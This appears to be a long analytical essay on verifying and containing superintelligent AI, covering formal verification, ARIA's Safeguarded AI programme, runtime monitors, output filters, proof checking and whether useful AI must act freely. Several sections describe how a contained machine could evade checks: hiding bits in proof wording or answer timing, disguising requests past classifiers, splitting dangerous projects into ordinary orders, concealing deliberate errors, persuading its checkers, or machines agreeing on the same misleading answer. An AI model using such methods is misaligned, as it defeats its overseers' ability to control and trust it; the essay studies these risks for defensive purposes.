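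*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a simpler, symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error this simplification introduces in some learned models. These measurements would help a verifier allow for the error, but measurements from familiar situations may not apply to unprecedented ones.

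### The DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA from a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T. Someone could misuse one to make part of a dangerous virus, so its owners might want proof that it will not do this. Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the applications that need no complicated world model.

Suppose biologists supply a list of forbidden DNA sequences, and a program refuses any DNA order that contains one of them. An engineer can prove that the program does this for orders of every length, without knowing any biology. But this doesn't prove that an approved order is harmless, because a dangerous sequence that nobody has studied won't be on the list. Biologists can't test every possible sequence, since there are about 2.6 × 10^120 that are 200 letters long.

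In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this gap between symbols and the physical world undermines the larger programme. Proving that a sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its condition, and nobody has either. He expects proofs about the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. He also doubts that AI will help researchers build much better models before it becomes dangerous.

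Dickson's other main objection is that a guarantee about a physical machine is hard to pass on. A buyer can check a proof about a synthesiser's design, but also has to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the design and that nobody has altered it. This weakens Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that guaranteed safe AI would become cheaper with use, because once researchers have good specifications and verification methods, each new system would be much cheaper to check. That may be true of the proofs, but someone would still have to inspect every machine.

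Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They make three points:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself need an accurate understanding of the world. If such systems are possible, accurate world models should be possible too.
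- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least states them openly, so that other people can challenge them.

The point about uncertainty is correct, but a guarantee can become too weak to be useful. In the drug example, a checker with no information about how the body removes the drug could approve only four doses.

The argument from dangerous plans is less convincing. A verifier has to rule out every plan that would cause harm, while an attacker needs only one that works. Someone might know enough biology to make one dangerous virus without knowing enough to tell whether any given genetic sequence is safe. People also might not be able to inspect or trust the AI system's understanding.

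The point about openness seems right and is a good reason to use even imperfect world models, but it doesn't make the assumptions true.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from observation. They still hope for an AI system that could verify that the risk from each sequence is below a cautious limit. Such a system would need a model of how molecular structures cause disease, which is much harder to produce than a list.

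Operators who can't wait for such a model could use a list of permitted sequences instead of forbidden ones. The synthesiser would make only DNA that experts had already judged safe, and an engineer could prove that it made nothing else. This would protect far better against unknown viruses, but it would also block every new sequence, including any that a superintelligence had designed for a new medicine.

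### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop tools for this kind of verification. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, and is due to end in late 2027. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, later replaced him as director, and he became an adviser. The programme's plans changed considerably, according to its revised thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*) and to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page:

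| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continuing, with wider aims and more money |
| Machine learning | Give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications | Test the approach on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Early projects continuing, but the second phase dropped in favour of cybersecurity |
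| Influence on policy | Build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified gatekeeper | International agreement in time judged less likely, with more emphasis on making society resilient |

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work because AI had improved faster than it expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon without its help. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every team applying for the £18 million.

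ARIA dropped the second phase of physical applications for a different reason. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than offering it as a general chat service. Its hypothesis was that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it concluded that rapid progress had disproved this. Neither decision shows that proofs about physical systems are impossible, but the programme will now do less to test whether Dickson is right about them.

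The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had begun work on applications by April 2025. One Oxford team set out to check AI systems that manage business processes. Another planned to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. A third team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI* page, the company has also contributed to ARIA's tools by developing Petrinaut, a browser-based program for drawing and simulating systems with several processes running at once. These are useful steps towards a guarantee, but a model of a supply chain doesn't by itself show that an AI system will run the chain safely.

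The cybersecurity work is more immediately practical. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice, ARIA invited teams in May 2026 to build and verify security-critical software, with awards of £2.5–3.5 million each, and offered £2–3 million for a team to attack it. ARIA later opened a rolling call in which teams would work in eight-week cycles and a central partner would try to break each system. It had not yet announced the winners of the first call.

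Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. An earlier American programme gives some reason to expect this to work. Ammann notes that verified components in that programme, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter that could carry a crew.

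AI is also making such proofs quicker to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove several security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. When the researchers tested older versions with known flaws, the system found the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification.

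Cybersecurity, like isolation, is well suited to formal verification because most of the relevant facts are inside computers. But verifying a firewall wouldn't prove that an authorised command to a power station is safe.

The revised thesis still includes specifications that deal with harm directly, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Richens and colleagues use a similar comparison. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes are harmful and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, people will need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected could help set the acceptable level of risk.

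## Can the outputs be checked instead of the program?

Operators who can't verify a machine's program could run the machine in isolation and check whatever it tries to send out. They could do this without knowing how the machine works, as long as they had a way to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

How hard an output is to check depends on what kind of output it is. If the machine sends commands to a device, such as "open valve 3", a small program can compare each command with a rule. If it sends a formal proof, or a program with a proof attached, a computer can check every step of the proof. If it gives open-ended advice, nobody can check the effects by examining the text, because they depend on what readers do with the advice.

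### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor can check commands as the machine issues them. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program takes and can intervene only by stopping the program. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which prevents a program from passing on what it has read. The monitor works as follows:

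1. At the start, it allows every step.
2. When the program reads a file, the monitor records that this has happened.
3. From then on, it allows every step except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the monitor stops the program before the message leaves.

The monitor works just as well on a program that nobody understands.

Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule has these features:

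- It judges each run of the program separately, regardless of what the program might have done in other runs.
- Every breach becomes apparent at some definite step.
- Nothing the program does later can undo a breach.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. A safety property means that a particular bad thing never happens, such as a user opening a file without permission.

A rule that every user must eventually get access to a printer isn't a safety property, because someone who has waited a year might still get access tomorrow. Setting a maximum wait of, say, ten seconds makes the rule a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a maximum wait measured in program steps, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

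Monitors protect people better against harmful actions than against harmful inaction. In Schneider's example of an online sale, once the customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

A rule against leaking secrets isn't a safety property either. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only what the program actually sends. Operators can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

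The monitor must also be out of the program's reach, or the program could alter it. And it must recognise every way of performing the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways of sending a message, some well hidden, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

### Interventions that fail or come too late

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that the monitor needs an intervention that doesn't itself break the rule, and that it must be able to intervene in time. For example, a monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce a rule that a program must never stop. If the program were flying an aircraft, the monitor would need a second program that could take over.

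In one example, a monitor detects a breach too late to prevent it. Only one program at a time should use a certain resource. When a program signals that it has finished, a service gives the resource to another program and can't take it back. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor detects the breach, but two programs already have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which no procedure can do for every program.

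Physical commands can create the same problem. Suppose a chemical mixture is safe only while the machine keeps cooling it. Once the monitor has allowed the mixing, blocking further commands can't prevent an explosion and might cause one. Engineers would have to install a cooling system that works without the machine, or make the monitor refuse the mixing command.

Operators can enforce some other rules by editing a program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. An untrusted program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. A monitor can't enforce this because it would have to compare the real run with an imaginary one without the file, and might have to wait forever to learn whether they match. But an editing tool can change the program so that any list of files it requests leaves out the secret one. Programs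 that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

If a system prevents every program from breaking a rule, nobody has to work out which programs would have broken it. The same approach could help with containment, since a machine can't leak a password it never receives, however intelligent it is.

### Leaks and missing answers

Monitors watch a program from outside, whereas the gatekeeper that Pérez-Acle describes can also read the program's text. His Theorem 1 shows that some rules remain out of reach even then. It asks whether one method could eventually expose every program that breaks a rule, and whether one could eventually clear every program that keeps it:

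| Rule | Expose every program that breaks it? | Clear every program that keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

As with the halting problem, many particular programs are still easy to judge.

Some leaks are easy to prove. If a program publishes 0 when it receives one secret and 1 when it receives the other, a record of the two runs proves the leak. But a program can also leak a secret by staying silent. Pérez-Acle describes one that publishes 0 immediately if it receives the first secret. If it receives the second, it runs some Turing machine M and publishes 0 only if M stops. If M never stops, the program's silence reveals the secret. An observer can't prove this leak by watching the output, because however long they wait, M might still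 stop later.

For similar reasons, checking outputs can't always show whether a program obeys the rule that it must answer every request. One program responds to request number n by running M for n steps, then answers unless M has stopped. It answers every request only if M never stops, so a billion answered requests don't show that it will answer the next. Another program runs M after every request and answers only if M stops. If M never stops, the program breaks the rule, but nobody can show this just by waiting.

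Pérez-Acle concludes that rules should, where possible, require the program to do something observable, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Once the program has done this, a finite record proves that it complied, and nothing it does later can change that.

Operators can also set a deadline, such as "answer within an hour", and easily check it by waiting an hour. A deadline works less well for secrecy, because a test with a time limit can wrongly reject a program that publishes the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds. In his Simulation 4, Pérez-Acle examined 5,433 wrongful rejections with a limit of 1,024 steps and 5,434 with a limit of 4,096, and found that this difference in speed explained all of them. The test made no mistakes on the 305,340 rule-keeping programs that stopped within the limit for both secrets.

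These rejections are mistakes only because Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing. Anyone who timed one of these programs could tell which secret it had received, so an operator worried about leaks should probably want the test to reject them.

### Replacing outputs that fail a check

Melo and colleagues propose a filter for the outputs of any machine that always halts. The filter uses what they call a judge function, which recognises acceptable outputs. If the judge function accepts an output, the filter releases it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter releases a standard reply that the judge function is known to accept. Everything the filter releases therefore satisfies the judge function, whatever the machine does.

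They illustrate this with a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce 1.3, which can't be a probability. A function that turns any number above 1 into 1 and any number below 0 into 0 guarantees a valid probability, but the estimate may still be wrong.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of filter, because the filter doesn't have to decide whether the original machine would have broken the rule. As with the secret file, operators change what the machine can do instead of predicting its behavior. They have to run the judge function on every output, which takes time, and the standard reply will often be less useful than the output it replaces.

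The guarantee is only as good as the judge function. For a drug pump, the function could simply compare the dose with a limit. For text, developers currently train classifiers to recognise harmful outputs. Melo and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers, which do this for language models, but note that a learned filter provides no proof. A superintelligence could look for harmful outputs that the classifier would mistakenly approve.

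The machine could also disguise its outputs. Melo and colleagues describe how someone could translate a forbidden request into a form that a machine would accept, then translate the machine's answer back. The filter would check only the disguised version.

Every input must also have an acceptable reply. This is easy for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but harder for a machine controlling a car that is about to crash, because every available command may hurt someone.

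Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not carry over to an AI agent, because an agent runs its model in a loop and the judge function examines only one output at a time. Suppose the function approves any dose of up to 100 mg. An agent could request ten such doses in an hour, and the filter would release them all. The operators could fix this by giving the judge function a running total. But if an agent spread a dangerous project over hundreds of ordinary orders to different laboratories, the judge function would have to recognise the whole project from its parts.

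### Claims that a computer can check

Some work is hard to produce but easy to check. For example, finding the factors of 2^67 − 1 by hand takes a long search, but anyone can confirm that 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 are the factors by multiplying them.

A small program can check a formal proof that no human could have found, because every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Proof-carrying code can be checked the same way, since it comes with a formal proof that it meets a stated safety policy. Requiring proofs that can be checked like this may be the best way to get useful work out of a superintelligence that nobody trusts.

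In a recent example of this approach, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased AI model on 6 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, the proof language that Keel's developers used.

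OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs. Until it does, people would have to check more than 200 main results themselves, if each family has one main result.

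Checking a superintelligent machine's outputs may be harder than checking a colleague's work. In the Scientific American article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helps run the First Proof project, described how difficult it had been to judge answers from language models. He said that reviewers were tempted to think, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Reviewers usually concentrate on the steps where a competent author might slip. This helps little when the errors are in unexpected places, and it would help even less if a superintelligence had hidden an error deliberately.

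AI systems can also produce proofs faster than people can review them. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, saying that mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of each for at least a decade. It provided Lean versions and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, though Willison (2026) points out that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Failed attempts don't make the successful proofs less reliable.

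### What a correct proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its readers think it means.

For example, a shop might want proof that a program never sells more goods than the shop has in stock. Someone writes this in Lean as "stock minus orders is never less than zero", using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement is therefore true of every program, including one that accepts five orders for three items. Lean would accept the proof, but the shop would learn nothing about the program from it.

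Schneider describes several ways to look for such mistakes. People can derive consequences from a formal rule and see whether they make sense, try the rule on particular cases, or build a prototype. In the shop's case, someone could try the rule with five orders and three items in stock. The rule allows this, so it must be wrong.

Operators would be wise to write the formal statement themselves and let the superintelligence supply only the proof. If the machine also wrote the statement, it could choose one that looked right but was weaker than the operators intended. The approach works well when operators know exactly what they want to prove, but they might find it hard to state a theorem in a branch of mathematics that the machine had invented.

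A correct proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes, or that it is safe to publish. A fast method for breaking the encryption banks use could come with a correct proof that it works. The proof would make the method more dangerous, because criminals would know they could rely on it.

### Why checking advice fails

People would mostly want a superintelligence to answer practical questions, such as how to end a recession or prevent a war, rather than prove theorems. It might reply with a long report. Checkers could confirm the report's arithmetic and look up its sources, but that wouldn't show what would happen if people followed its recommendations.

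A report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, it could list ten real risks of one policy and omit equally serious risks of another. To notice the omission, the checkers would have to know about the missing risks, but they consulted the machine because their own knowledge was more limited.

Advice can also change the facts it describes. If a trusted machine predicts that a bank will fail next week, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A checker who later compared the prediction with events would conclude that the machine had been right.

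People who check the machine's messages have to read them, so a message that could persuade people to do something harmful might also persuade the checkers to approve the message. Operators could have a program check the messages instead, but the program would need a definition of harm and a model of how people respond to what they read.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a machine that acts on the world only by answering questions. They reviewed ways of controlling it and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted machine but could still be dangerous. The people questioning it can do what it can't, such as connecting it to the internet, and its answers may persuade them to do so.

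Bostrom later suggested building several slightly different machines and showing people an answer only if all the machines agreed. This might catch a falsehood that only one machine had a reason to tell. It would help less if the machines had similar aims, since each might work out that the same misleading answer would serve those aims best.

### Hidden channels

An output can also carry a message that the checker doesn't notice. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure the program won't pass the data to its author. The program could write the data to a file the author can read, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program could read the data from the changes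 in speed.

Lampson called the last of these a covert channel, meaning a route that nobody intended to carry information. The cache delays that troubled seL4's developers can serve as one. Lampson suggested that the operating system could hide such signals by making the program's visible effects follow a pattern the customer had approved, for example by slowing the program down.

A long answer has room for hidden messages. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the machine can write each step in two equally valid ways. It can then choose among 2^100 versions, all of which would pass the proof checker, so its choice could encode a message of 100 bits, about 12 characters of ordinary text.

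### Twenty yes-or-no answers

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to superintelligent machines. One of the restrictions he considered was to let the machine answer only yes or no. Each answer then carries at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2^n alternatives:

| Number of answers | Alternatives they can distinguish |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 |
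| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10^120 |

People could learn a lot from a machine that is only allowed to give a few yes-or-no answers, because 20 such answers are enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. If chemists want to find the most promising of 1,048,576 possible drugs, they can give each drug a number written as 20 binary digits. They can then ask the machine whether the first digit of the best drug's number is 1, then ask about the second digit, and so on.

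But the machine could use the same 20 answers to direct the chemists to the most dangerous item on the list. They would be safe only if every item was safe to make and test, so they would have to check the whole list before asking. With 400 answers, the machine could specify any DNA sequence of 200 letters, since each letter takes two yes-or-no answers, and nobody could check a list of all those sequences.

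The limit also holds only if the machine has no way to send information besides its yes-or-no answers. If it can refuse to answer, it has three possible replies, and 20 replies can distinguish about 3.5 billion alternatives. If it can instead choose in which second of a minute each yes or no arrives, each answer has 120 possible forms, and 20 answers can carry about 138 bits instead of 20. The operators could prevent both by holding every answer until the end of the minute and treating a refusal as a no.

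Limiting the number of bits a machine can output does not limit the harm its answers can do. If a government asks it whether a new vaccine is safe for everyone, a false yes could harm millions of people.

Operators could guard against false answers by accepting a yes only if the machine supplied a formal proof of the statement. A checker inside the isolated system would examine the proof and then delete it, so that no message hidden in it could get out. The operators would see only whether the machine had proved the statement. If the checker was sound and the statement meant what they intended, they could rely on every yes. They could conclude much less from a no, because the statement might be false, the machine might have failed to find a proof, or it might have found one and withheld it.

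This combination would work well for mathematics and for many questions about software. The vaccine question would still need a world model.

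## Do epidemics, poverty and climate change need unrestricted machines?

Alfonseca and colleagues would probably reply that mathematics and software are irrelevant because restricted machines couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They give no evidence for this claim and don't examine what any of the three problems requires.

Their wording is weaker than their conclusion. They want machines that "help us with" these problems, and helping is easier than solving them unaided. They also object only to the limits of "available" verification techniques, so their argument may apply more to the tools of 2021 than to verification in general. CSER replies that an AI need not run arbitrary subroutines, but it doesn't test this on a real problem either.

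The premise about usefulness combines three claims:

- The problems need arbitrary computation, so the machine must be able to run any program for as long as it takes.
- They need live sensing, so the machine must receive up-to-date information about the world.
- They need freedom to act, so the machine must be able to carry out its plans without waiting for a person or a filter to approve them.

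The claim about action, which comes from the paper's definition of a superintelligent machine, matters most for containment because nobody can contain a machine that must be free to do whatever it decides. By contrast, a machine can work under a generous time limit with little loss, and a proof can cover live readings.

We can test the claims on systems that already work on each problem. None is close to superintelligent, so they can show that a restricted machine can help, but they can't rule out that an unrestricted one would help far more.

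### Drugs and vaccines

EDEN is a family of AI models from Basecamp Research that design antibiotics and vaccines. According to the company's press release *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, published by AAP, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested peptides (short chains of amino acids) that EDEN had designed as antibiotics. In the laboratory, 97% were active against bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list. The researchers also tested one candidate in mice infected with a multidrug-resistant bacterium.

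Designing peptides doesn't need unlimited computation, because a peptide is short and the model can stop after a set number of steps. The model doesn't need live sensors, because it learned from stored biological data. It also doesn't act on its designs, since laboratory staff decide which peptides to make and test.

EDEN hasn't yet helped fight an actual epidemic. A peptide that kills bacteria in a dish may turn out to be poisonous or useless in a patient. No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US regulator as of August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a technology company's blog. But in 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a Covid-19 vaccine built around a protein particle that scientists at the University of Washington had designed with older software.

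Drug trials are slow because researchers have to wait to see how a drug affects people. An unrestricted machine would have to wait too, unless it could predict those effects without a trial. Such a prediction would require the kind of model of the human body that Dickson says nobody has.

### Cash payments in Togo

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to give cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* notes that governments often lack recent and reliable data on how each family lives.

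Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how Togo used phone records instead:

1. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards.
2. They matched the answers to each person's phone records, such as patterns of calls and texts.
3. They trained a model to estimate poverty from the phone records alone.
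4. They applied the model to other subscribers, and the programme gave priority to those it estimated to be poorest.

The model wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than the government's other option, which was to choose recipients by where they lived. That made it a good emergency measure, but it would have left out 9–35% more than a complete register of households, which Togo didn't have.

The same researchers later studied the payments in a randomised trial, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023). Surveys showed that recipients had better food security and mental health, but estimates based on phone data did not detect the improvement. The 2022 paper had suggested that phone data might identify the people whose consumption had fallen most after a disaster. The trial casts some doubt on this, because the model seems much better at telling rich from poor than at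 detecting recent changes.

The model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each person. It can use records from earlier months, though fresh ones would help after a flood or an earthquake. Software sent the money to mobile accounts, but it could only pay a set sum to someone who met the government's rules. An engineer could prove that such a program never pays the same account twice in a month or exceeds its budget, but nobody could prove that it pays the poorest people, because the phone records don't show for certain who they are.

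Better targeting doesn't increase the amount of money available. A superintelligence might find policies that would make the whole country richer. It could describe them without being free to act, but the government would have to be willing to adopt them. If the government refused, a machine free to act could overrule it, which is what containment is supposed to prevent.

### Weather forecasts in Europe

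The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a neural network called AIFS alongside its traditional model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. It first issued ensemble forecasts from the network in June 2024 (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*). An ensemble is a set of slightly varied forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. The ensemble version became operational in July 2025.

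Each pass through the network advances the forecast by six hours, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 passes and the full ensemble of 51 forecasts takes 3,060. ECMWF (2025) says this is more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the network's errors are 5–15% lower than the physics model's for most variables over the 15 days. Its rainfall forecasts are as good as the physics model's up to a day further ahead. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km compared with the physics model's 9 km, so ECMWF still needs the physics model for fine detail. These are ECMWF's own figures, though it publishes the verification results.

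AIFS supports the claim about sensing. A forecast made without recent observations would soon be worthless, and the network relies on a physics-based system to turn those observations into a starting estimate of the atmosphere's state. But AIFS doesn't act on its forecasts. National weather services decide whether to issue a warning, and other people decide whether to evacuate.

Better forecasts help people adapt to climate change, but they don't reduce emissions. Planning emissions cuts involves projections over decades, which also take a limited amount of computation. A climate model that simulates a century in half-hour steps stops after about 1.75 million steps. Scientists would like finer grids and a better understanding of clouds, but a machine that could run forever wouldn't provide either.

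The three cases compare as follows:

| | EDEN | Aid targeting in Togo | AIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live data? | Not needed | Useful, but not essential | Essential |
| Who acts on the output? | Laboratory scientists | The government, through a fixed payment program | Weather services and the public |
| Measured result | 97% of peptides active in laboratory tests | 4–21% fewer poor people left out than with geographic targeting | Errors 5–15% lower than the physics model's |

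The paper is therefore right about sensing in one of the three cases and wrong about arbitrary computation and freedom to act in all three, at least for the kind of help these systems give.

These systems are much weaker evidence that verification works. A program that always stops can still be wrong, and the developers relied on tests and trials, not proofs. Nobody has proved a limit on how far AIFS can underestimate a cyclone. People are protected mainly because the systems can't do much by themselves.

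### The case for open-ended search

A defender of the paper could say that these examples are too easy because each system answers a question people already knew how to ask. Much of the most valuable research instead starts when someone notices something they weren't looking for. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives the example of CRISPR, which scientists first noticed as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. A program that designs peptides would never have reported that sequence. A general agent can decide what looks interesting, write a program to investigate it and change direction when it finds something surprising, but its operators can't list its steps in advance.

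Anthropic's own announcement in September 2026 is a possible example. The company asked its model Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and little-studied reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* describes the search:

1. About 950 agents worked in parallel for around 21 hours, using some 210 million tokens.
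2. They went through more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 for closer analysis and narrowed these to 20.
3. One agent noticed a long array of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes.
4. The agents counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions.
5. Anthropic's scientists tested the candidate in a laboratory and found that the repeats give rise to a series of short RNAs.

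The enzyme was already known. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the claimed discovery was the significance of the repeats and of a neighbouring protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing.

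A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the AI had made the discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Rodríguez Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026).

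Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken the work. He thought that either information about it had somehow reached the model in training or, more plausibly, people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

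Outsiders can't settle this from the published accounts. Anthropic's reply concerns published work, and Mestre's work was unpublished, so both could be telling the truth. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, which fits Mestre's preferred explanation.

We can judge the paper's premise without settling whether the agents found the system independently. If they did, an open-ended search succeeded in 21 hours on stored data. If Mestre's work or expert guidance led them to it, the episode is weaker evidence for what general agents can do. If his group had already found the same system, people could find it without an autonomous search by hundreds of agents.

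Specialised tools can also go beyond what people already know. *Teaching AI to Invent Enzymes Nature Never Imagined* describes work on enzymes for reactions that no living thing is known to perform. Such a tool can produce something new within the task its designers set, but it won't identify a different task that is more important. General agents may have an advantage there.

### Search with a deadline and a person in charge

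Operators could keep much of that advantage by letting the machine search freely within a time limit while people approve each experiment. Anthropic's search already worked roughly like this. A 24-hour limit would have changed nothing, the agent sent its finding to people for review, and human scientists did all the laboratory work.

The machine's ability to suggest experiments matters a great deal. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose, every test gives a reliable answer, and researchers want to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the possible range. They need about 1,000 evenly spaced tests if they fix all the doses in advance, but only ten if they choose each dose after seeing the last result, because they can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time.

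A machine keeps this advantage if it proposes each dose and waits for permission, but loses it if it can only analyse old results. The researchers must approve ten tests but still avoid the other 990. So most of the benefit in this example comes from choosing the experiment, and very little from running it without permission.

Waiting for approval costs time, and how much this matters depends on how long everything else takes. Here are two invented cases:

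| | Machine's analysis | Human approval | Test | Speed without approval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory experiment | 1 hour | 1 day | 2 weeks | 1.07 times as fast |
| Software experiment | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 16 times as fast |

In the laboratory, most of the delay comes from waiting for cells or animals, so removing the human reviewer would save about 7% of the time. In software, the reviewer causes nearly all of the delay. Work on epidemics, poverty and climate change involves many slow physical and political steps, so approval would often take up a small part of the total time. That part would be larger if robots made experiments much faster or a machine ran thousands at once.

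The reviewers may also approve something dangerous because they don't understand it. Operators can limit the damage by restricting what the laboratory contains. Anthropic says its laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect humans, so a mistaken approval there should do less harm than in a laboratory that does. Someone could still make a new pathogen from an approved design.

### Tools and agents

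AI researchers have argued for years over whether machines that only give advice could compete with machines that act. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts how Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012 for neglecting this difference. In his terms, tools and agents both calculate the best action, but a tool shows it to the user while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default.

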